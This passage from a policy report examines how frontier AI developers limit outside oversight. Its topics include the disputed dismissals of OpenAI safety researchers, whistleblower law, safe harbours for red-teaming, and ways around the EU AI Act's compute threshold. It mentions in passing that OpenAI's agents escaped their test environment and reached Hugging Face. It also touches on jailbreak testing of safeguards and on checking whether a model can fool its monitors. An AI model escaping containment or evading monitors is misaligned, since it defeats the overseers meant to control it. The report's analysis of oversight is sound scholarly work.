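Wider access won't help much without enough people to use it. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and METR's struggle with the Hugging Face transcripts lends his claim some support. Both companies' agreements are too recent to show how the companies will use their power to redact. How often OpenAI declined to attest to its own staff's statements will be one of the more revealing details in Apollo's forthcoming reports.

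## Whether employers' and platforms' rights cut off staff and independent researchers

Unlike outside evaluators, employees and independent researchers do not need an invitation, because employees already have the information and researchers can test any model that is on sale. A developer that wants to limit what they disclose has to use the rights every company has to dismiss staff, protect its secrets, set terms for its products and go to court. Companies mostly use these rights for reasons unrelated to oversight, but they sometimes use them against the only people who could have told outsiders about a problem.

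### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Before joining OpenAI, he and Balesni led a 2025 paper on why developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Wang and more than a thousand other AI company staff had signed a petition for a slower pace of frontier development.

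*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, begins with an argument over new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies to rule out such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this second proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

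On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak investigation. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

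The three researchers OpenAI fired say it gave each of them a different reason, and none in writing. Korbak's post on X, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for spending months warning about the loss of monitorability. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential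 information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. These statements leave it unclear what Wang is supposed to have done wrong.

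Nobody disputes that some of the researchers used disappearing messages, or that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. They disagree about whether any secrets got out and why OpenAI acted. The messages are gone, so they can't be used to settle the disagreement. OpenAI could reasonably object that this prevented it from checking what its staff had shared, but the researchers also lost evidence that might have cleared them.

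The company's account has some merit. In posts reproduced in a commentary by Mowshowitz, Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, and Balesni had said he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. If OpenAI had wanted to punish criticism, it could have acted sooner. It also had reason to worry about insiders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, federal agents later arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Nothing links that case to the three researchers.

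On the other side, OpenAI dismissed the researchers while it was still deciding how much outsiders should see, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access. The company has published no evidence, and its critics can point to earlier cases. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted in 2024 that OpenAI had reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch, citing sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. The reasons for these dismissals are also contested, so they are weak evidence of what happened in October, but they help explain why many outsiders believed the researchers.

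Whether the October dismissals were lawful is unsettled, partly because the two sides disagree about the motive. Employment in California is generally "at will", which means an employer needs no particular reason to dismiss someone but may not do so for a reason the law forbids, such as retaliation for a protected report.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for pulling back from METR. In November, however, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, though it was narrower than METR had proposed. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, urging him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why it was a fireable offence.

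### Paying for silence

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Within about a week OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it.

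In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights. A federal rule forbids companies to impede reports to the Commission about possible securities violations, and a contract's wording alone can break it. In 2015 the engineering firm KBR paid $130,000 to settle a case over a confidentiality statement, even though the Commission knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from reporting.

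If the complaint was right, some of OpenAI's terms were unlawful, so the promise not to criticise the company is a better example of lawful conduct undermining oversight. It covered true statements about risks that broke no law, so a former employee who kept to it could not have told a journalist that a safety team was short of staff. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

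OpenAI backed down over its exit terms because anyone could judge the written wording. The dismissals are harder to assess because they have to be judged by the company's motive, and the company holds most of the evidence about that.

### Which warnings the law protects

Since 2024, the law has begun to cover some risks that involve no rule-breaking. The table lists the main protections that might help an employee of a frontier developer, including one that Congress has not passed.

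| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute | The Attorney General, federal authorities, responsible people inside the company |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Public bodies, responsible people inside the company |
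| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, some contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work | A breach, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose | Internal channels, the authorities and, under conditions, the public |
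| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees, contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger | People inside the company, the government |

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They leave out the statute's second ground, which protects reports that a developer has broken its own published safety framework, even without a risk of that size. Their criticism still holds when the developer has followed a weak framework.

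The federal bill would set a lower bar by protecting warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who tells a government body that a model might escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. They say it is unclear whether present law would protect that employee. The actual events may have been similar. The House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

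The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November, after its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September. A near-identical amendment to the annual defence bill gave it a second route through Congress.

The European directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It goes further than the American laws by defining a breach to include conduct that defeats the object or purpose of a rule. An employee in Paris who reported that a developer was hiding serious incidents among trivial ones might be protected even if the developer had kept to the letter of its reporting duty. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

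None of these laws lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but an outside evaluator such as METR is neither. European law also protects some public disclosures, such as those made when the public is in imminent danger, but a private message to one evaluator is hardly a public disclosure.

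If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for warning his superiors about monitorability, SB 53 may protect him, provided he had reasonable cause to believe that losing monitorability posed a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. If OpenAI instead dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, the statute probably doesn't protect him, even if everything he said was true and useful to the investigation.

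A legislature could add evaluators to the list. Developers could reasonably object that employees might then pass secrets to any sympathetic group that called itself an evaluator, so the law could cover only organisations that a regulator has approved and that have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. Developers could also act without a new law. The European directive lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, and nothing obvious prevents an American developer from appointing one of its own evaluators to do the same. In their letter, the dismissed researchers asked only that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

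### Testing a product that bans testing

A developer can cut off independent researchers by suspending their accounts. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it for that help, often many times and in ways designed to get past its safeguards. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's terms of use forbade users to bypass its safety mitigations. A developer's automated filters can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, so the company has a good reason to suspend accounts used this way. But a ban can end a study halfway through and prevent the researcher from checking whether a later version fixed the problem.

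*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, early 2024) examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Several of these developers promised not to sue people who looked for conventional security bugs, but the promises rarely covered wider safety research, such as testing whether a model gives dangerous advice. The paper proposed two safe harbours. Under the legal one, developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers in advance or by providing an independent appeal against suspension. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue does not restore lost access.

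Those findings are now almost three years old, and developers revise their policies often. Some have since opened official routes for this kind of testing. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could find a single prompt that defeated GPT-5's safeguards on a set of biology questions. Participants had to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Such testing helps OpenAI fix its model but does much less for public oversight, because participants could not freely publish what they learned. Longpre and others were still calling for safe harbours in a 2025 follow-up paper.

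The law gives researchers some protection from prosecution but little from being banned by platforms. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not bringing charges under the federal computer-crime statute over good-faith security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that researchers had requested for testing AI systems for bias and other harms, partly because the obstacles they described came from the platforms' control of their own services rather than from copyright law.

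In 2021 Facebook shut down a New York University project by disabling the accounts of researchers who were collecting data on political advertisements from volunteers. Facebook said that an order from the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy, but a Commission official replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook's stated reason was weak, but its terms still let it disable the accounts.

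AI researchers can download a model with open weights and test it on their own computers, where the developer has no account to close. The New York team had no such alternative, and AI researchers don't have it for closed frontier models.

### The 2025 subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of its founders, had brought to challenge its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Most of the nonprofits had criticised the restructuring. One was Encode, a small advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53. A sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home in August. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another small watchdog, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office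 and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with him. Those are legitimate questions in a lawsuit, since the court might have wanted to know if Musk had secretly paid for the campaign. Encode denied taking his money. Kwon's reply also explains the questions about funding much better than the request for messages about a state safety bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure.

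Calvin said in October 2025 that Encode had objected and handed over nothing, and that OpenAI had not pursued the matter. If so, no judge had to decide whether the requests went too far. Serving a subpoena is lawful in itself, but federal rules require the serving party to avoid imposing an undue burden.

Encode and the Midas Project both publicised their subpoenas rather than staying silent. But the subpoenas took up their time and required legal help, and Johnston said insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. OpenAI could bear such burdens far more easily than a group with a handful of staff. An organisation that kept quiet about a subpoena would also be much less likely to appear in the press coverage.

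### Whether testimony can show a chilling effect

Almost all the evidence that these practices frighten people comes from the people making that claim. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. The researchers made a similar claim in their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Both are second-hand accounts from people in a dispute with the company. Mowshowitz notes that current OpenAI staff had not commented. They may have been afraid, but they may also have believed their employer or thought it improper to discuss colleagues.

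American courts have been wary of such evidence. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs alleged only a "subjective" chill, with no specific harm to themselves. That rule concerns who may sue. People deciding whether to trust a developer need less proof, but they do need some reason to think that the fear changes what employees do.

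OpenAI's staff don't know which act led the company to dismiss the three researchers. It might have been using Signal, talking to Greenblatt, opposing a model design or something that OpenAI has not disclosed. A cautious employee will avoid all the known possibilities, including those the company would have tolerated. This would happen even if OpenAI had an excellent reason for the dismissals but kept it private. OpenAI may be right to protect the privacy of former staff, but it could publish rules on outside contacts without discussing the people it dismissed.

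Some staff speak anyway. When the 2025 subpoenas became public, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised them on X and said he was possibly risking his whole career. He kept his job. This suggests that the company tolerated at least some open criticism, and that a senior employee had thought it might not.

Records of what people do would be stronger evidence. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in June 2013. He could measure this because Wikipedia publishes its traffic. A developer could similarly count the reports in its anonymous channel before and after October 2026, and evaluators could count how often employees contacted them unprompted. Either number might fall for an innocent reason, such as better safeguards, so someone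 would also have to ask staff in a confidential survey whether they had held anything back. SB 53 requires large developers to run the anonymous channel but does not require them to publish how many people use it.

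## Whether developers can keep risky models outside the rules

A developer has little need to restrict evaluators, staff or researchers if the law imposes no requirements on its model. Whether a statute covers a model can depend on the developer's own decisions about how much computing power to use in training, which licence to apply and whether to let anyone outside the company use the model.

### Three ways around the EU's AI Act

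Yew and colleagues' taxonomy of avoision covers strategies that are lawful but contrary to the AI Act's intent, and that make economic sense for the firm. It sorts them into three tiers by whether they target the Act's scope, exemptions or categories.

A firm might try to escape the Act altogether by arguing that its AI falls outside the law's scope. It might run the AI in another country and have a person there read the output before deciding something about a customer in Paris. It could then argue that only the person's decision had reached the EU. Seed producers set a precedent when they worked around the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. The Act's drafters foresaw part of this problem. They wrote in one of the recitals, which explain the law's aims, that the Act should apply when a firm intends the output to be used in the EU.

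A firm might try to qualify for an exemption by describing commercial work as scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's practice of killing about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules.

A firm that targets the categories accepts that the Act applies but tries to have its product classed in a less regulated category. For example, the Act treats many AI systems used in schools as high-risk, so a firm could market a tool for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful there. Ford did something similar when it imported vans with rear seats, paid the lower duty on passenger vehicles, and then took the seats out. Yew and colleagues attribute a scheme like this to Chrysler, but Ford's is the well-documented case.

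The whaling and van cases are weaker precedents than they look because Japan and Ford both lost in court. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify as scientific research, and in 2019 a US appeals court held that Ford's vans had been cargo vehicles all along. Neither scheme would therefore pass the taxonomy's test of lawfulness, but both show that a firm can benefit for years before a court rules on its conduct.

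For the economic test, Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. These costs could matter a great deal to a small firm, but a frontier developer would hardly notice €400,000 and would more plausibly want to avoid release delays or the Commission's power to test the model. A developer could also evaluate a model selectively or weakly so that it seems less capable than it is and stays in a less regulated category.

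### Research and open-source exemptions

The Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues argue that these words do not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could claim the exemption, keep its findings secret and build up patents, then bring the work to market once competitors had fallen behind. Data or models from the research could also end up in its products without anyone checking.

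Kwon and Casper (2026) read the exemption more narrowly in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They think it covers a model that researchers deliberately build with a flaw to study that flaw, but not a system that speeds up the development of commercial models. The word "sole" supports their reading, though they accept that the boundaries are untested.

The open-source exemption is now clearer. Yew and colleagues objected in June 2025 that the Act did not define a free and open-source licence, so a firm could claim the exemption while sharing little. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published a few weeks later, dealt with much of this by excluding licences that allow only research or require companies to ask permission once they have a certain number of users. Charging for the model also rules out the exemption.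 Developers who qualify can skip most of the Act's documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that risk above a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so this threshold is the important boundary for the most powerful models.

### A smaller model with a large teacher

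A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities with far less computation, which could leave it below the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines estimate the computation for many language models as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

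6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is more than three times the threshold. The developer then trains a model with 70 billion parameters on another 15 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which the larger model wrote:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The smaller model appears to be well below the threshold, but the guidelines require the developer to also count the computation it used to generate non-public training data, including any data it threw away. The guidelines give no formula for this. A common approximation is two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10¹¹ operations for every token the larger model generates. Suppose the larger model generated 6 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best 2 trillion.

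| What the developer counts | Running total for the smaller model | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Generating the 2 trillion tokens it kept | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Generating the 4 trillion tokens it discarded | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Training the larger model, which the guidelines leave out | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The rule on discarded data therefore puts this developer over the threshold. It would have stayed below if it had filtered less strictly and generated fewer than about 4.6 trillion tokens in total. It could also have put the generated data online, because the guidelines do not count the computation used to generate public data. That would bring the counted computation back to 6.3 × 10²⁴, but competitors could then use the data too.

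The largest item, training the larger model, counts if the developer uses that model's parameters as the smaller one's starting point, but not if the smaller one learns from its output. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of how they got those abilities.

The guidelines also accept estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly reported 7.9 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.03 × 10²⁵.

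A separate company could use even more computation to retrain the larger model. Under the guidelines, it generally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. Here, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the threshold for a model built from scratch. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more computation on a bigger model, but it concedes that few modifications may currently reach the limit.

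### Whether the Commission can close the gap

Lawyers disagree about whether the computation used to train a model also counts towards a smaller model distilled from it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, says that it does. The Commission's guidelines, however, list the computation used to train a parent model in distillation among their exclusions. But they also treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer that merely shrank its large model might legally still have the same model. The smaller model in the example had a full training run of its own, mostly on other data, so it looks more like a new model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

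The threshold is also only a presumption. The Act covers any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the smaller model had such capabilities, the Act's text suggests that its developer would owe the extra duties regardless of the computation used to train it, and ignoring them might be unlawful.

However, the standard rises as the industry advances. A small model released this year might do everything last year's best model could, and be just as dangerous, without being among the most advanced.

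The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The extra duties start only when the Commission tells the developer of its decision, whereas for a model that crosses the threshold they start immediately. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

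The Commission's legal power to apply the extra safety rules to a risky small model narrows the gap but does not close it. The developer does not have to tell the Commission that the model exists, because at present only the computing rules trigger that duty. Officials would have to find the model themselves, and until they acted, the developer would owe none of the extra safety work unless the model already matched the most advanced ones.

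Another gap is temporary. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines say this deadline covers a model's whole life. On a plain reading, a developer could keep improving an old model through 2026 and still claim the 2027 deadline, because the improved versions would count as the same model.

### Models that stay inside the company

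Developers can avoid the usual trigger for regulation by deploying a model internally, which means using it for their own work without releasing it to the public. Most rules begin to apply in full only when a company puts a product on the market. But an internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one, and it may have access to the company's code and be able to start training runs or direct other models. It may also help build the next public model. Customers, researchers and rivals, who often notice problems with released models, never see it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an internally deployed model.

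Kwon and Casper compared frontier AI laws as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps. It is often unclear whether the laws cover internal use, developers assess models at fixed points although the models change continuously, and officials cannot independently find out which models a company is running. The table lists the clauses behind these findings. New York finalised its Act later, so some of the Act's details may have changed.

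| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal use count? | Yes, but the duty to review risk assessments applies before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law does not define | Same wording, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Probably, because putting a system into service includes a firm's "own use" |
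| When must the developer report on a particular model? | When it makes the model available to a third party | Same | When it places the model on the market |
| Which changes require an update? | The developer sets its own criteria | Same | Changes that give the developer reasonable grounds to think its safety case is materially undermined |
| What do officials regularly learn about internal use? | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Same | A high-level description of the developer's safety processes |
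| How fast must it report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | The duty covers the model's whole life |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, every two years | No, but they must notify the Commission of covered models that reach the threshold |

The two American laws cover internal use, so a developer cannot avoid them by keeping a model in-house. However, they require much less information about that model. Officials receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither law gives them a way to check the summaries. California's summaries are quarterly by default, but SB 53 lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

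European law is harder to interpret, and Kwon and Casper's account of it seems inconsistent. They argue that internal use probably brings a model under the EU AI Act, because one of the Act's recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But they also say that the AI Office will mostly see only a high-level framework for internal models, because the detailed report is due when a model is placed on the market. If they are right about the recital, the developer should have to submit the detailed report too.

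The Commission's guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are "essential" to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer support would probably qualify. A model that designs experiments for next year's product is a much less clear case, because it may not be essential to providing anything yet. A model that engineers use only in San Francisco may be outside the Act in any case, since the Act applies to systems put into service in the EU.

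European and American rules on updates share a weakness because they let the developer decide which changes matter. Suppose a company retrains an internal model every week, and each round makes it 2 per cent better at some risky task. The company might fairly call each change minor, but after 13 weeks the model would be about 29 per cent better. A quarterly summary might reveal the total gain, provided the company had tested the model again.

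Kwon and Casper think officials face a circular problem, because they need information to establish that a law covers a company but cannot demand it until they have done so. This problem is less serious for frontier developers, which are few and well known. It does arise for individual models, because officials cannot ask to test a model they have never heard of. Even New York's registration requirement identifies only the companies.

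Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company may be safer than selling it, and a law that made internal use too burdensome could discourage useful safety research. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether staff rely on it for important work or give it access to sensitive systems. This would target the risk well, but officials would have to trust the developer's description of what the model does. A limit on how much computation the company uses to run the model would be easier to verify, though it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

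### What developers could disclose

Most proposals for internal models ask for more transparency without saying what developers should disclose. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list specific disclosures in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The list would apply to any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the developer's core systems, even if the public can use the model too. That scope is sensible because releasing a model to the public does not make it safer to trust with such work.

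| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones, its scores on tests of AI research skills, and the share of internal computing it uses |
| Usage | Its tasks, how long it works without human direction, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model, and whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors |
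| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and what the company will do if the model behaves worryingly |

Developers could reasonably object that some of these answers would help competitors. The share of computing used for internal work, for example, might reveal a new training run months before release. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the public a summary and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest reporting test scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

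Anthropic has shown that some of this is practical. Before releasing its Mythos model, it published detailed test results and disclosed a significant jump in hacking ability. It also reported that staff felt about four times as productive with the model on average. One company's choice doesn't show whether others would do the same when the results were embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues also accept that summaries cannot remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they read.

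The figure for human review would probably be the most useful to outsiders because it is specific enough for an auditor to check. The rest of the list depends more on the developer's candour. Charnock and colleagues themselves mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have disclosed vulnerabilities it did not know about, so outsiders would still need access even if reports improved.

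### Avoidance or ordinary engineering

The main weakness in the case against developers is that it describes what they could do rather than what they have done. Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little documentation of avoision under the Act in practice, so they relied on examples involving whales and vans. Kwon and Casper compare legal texts and do not show that any company kept a model internal to escape the rules.

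Early enforcement of the Act mostly concerns other problems. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. Any that owed summaries had broken a rule rather than found a way around it. Others may not have owed them yet, because their models were old enough for the 2027 deadline.

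Other requests covered safety, security and independent evaluation, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Uuk (2026) reported in late November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Answers to these questions could eventually reveal a good deal about internal models, but the questions are not evidence that either company designed anything to avoid the law.

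Building a small model is particularly weak evidence that a developer wants to avoid the law. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example needs less than a fifth as much computation per token as the 400-billion-parameter one. That saving alone would justify building it even in a country with no AI law. Similarly, a company may keep a model internal because it is unfinished or too expensive to offer to customers.

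Better evidence would be a choice that went against the developer's other interests and made sense only because of the rule. For example, a developer might stop training at 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations even though its own forecasts showed that a little more training would noticeably improve the model, or publish a valuable set of generated data just before calculating its total. Emails about the threshold would be stronger evidence still, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

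If developers were avoiding the threshold, an unusual number of models should fall just under 10²⁵ operations, with few just above it. Economists look for a similar pattern in tax data, where incomes bunch just below the point at which a higher rate begins. The 30 per cent margin of error would blur the pattern among models, and most developers do not publish exact figures. The Commission could still look for it, because developers of general-purpose models must normally document their training computation and provide it on request. It could not count on figures for small open-source models, since the Act exempts their developers from that documentation.

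## Whether lobbying and revocable promises weaken oversight

A developer can keep a model just under the EU's computing threshold, but it might gain more by influencing where officials set the threshold, or by offering a voluntary promise that makes a rule look unnecessary. Lobbying is generally lawful and, in the United States, constitutionally protected. A company can also usually withdraw a promise it made to the public at large.

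Critics say lobbying leads to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the interests of the regulated industry. To prove this, they would have to show both that a company tried to influence a rule and that its influence made the rule worse for the public. Most of the evidence is about companies' attempts to influence rules.

### Counting attempts at influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of influence, including lobbying, political donations, officials moving to companies they used to regulate, and publicity campaigns against a rule. Seven researchers met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation, and drew up the list from those discussions and earlier work on regulatory capture. They then tested it on 100 articles.

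The researchers had collected 25 of these articles themselves, choosing them at random from a larger set. The other 75 came from a Google News search that returned 24,629 results from periods around four events: the UK's AI summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act in 2023 and early 2024, the Seoul summit in 2024, and the Paris summit in 2025. The researchers kept only stories from Reuters, which an earlier analysis had rated the most reliable of 11,520 news sites. They narrowed these to 181 relevant stories and sampled 75.

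Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern for another 44, and chose no patterns in common for 35. They settled the disagreements by discussion, but another team could easily have got different numbers.

The final count was 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape research or public debate, and what the study calls "elusion of law", which includes disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws. About half the articles also contained an argument for the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or creates red tape (15).

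Some of these patterns, such as bribery, are plainly unlawful, so the total can't measure how much *lawful* influence companies have. The frequencies also depend heavily on how the team found its articles. Lobbying appears in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected (ten articles) but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample (about two). The first figure is probably high because of what the researchers were looking for, and the second may be low because reporters see little of the lobbying that happens.

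The study also counts it as capture when a government repeats the industry's arguments. A minister who says a rule would eliminate jobs may be doing a company's bidding, but may also have heard a good argument or believed it already. Readers can rarely tell which from a news story. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether any of the patterns changed a regulation, and offer the results as a source of hypotheses.

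Comparing drafts of the EU's AI Act comes closer to showing that lobbying had an effect. In 2023 Time magazine published a paper in which OpenAI had told EU officials that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Earlier drafts of the Act would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, but the version the European Parliament approved that June did not. OpenAI got what it wanted, although other companies had asked for the same thing and legislators had their own reasons to change the text.

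### Safety research as an argument against rules

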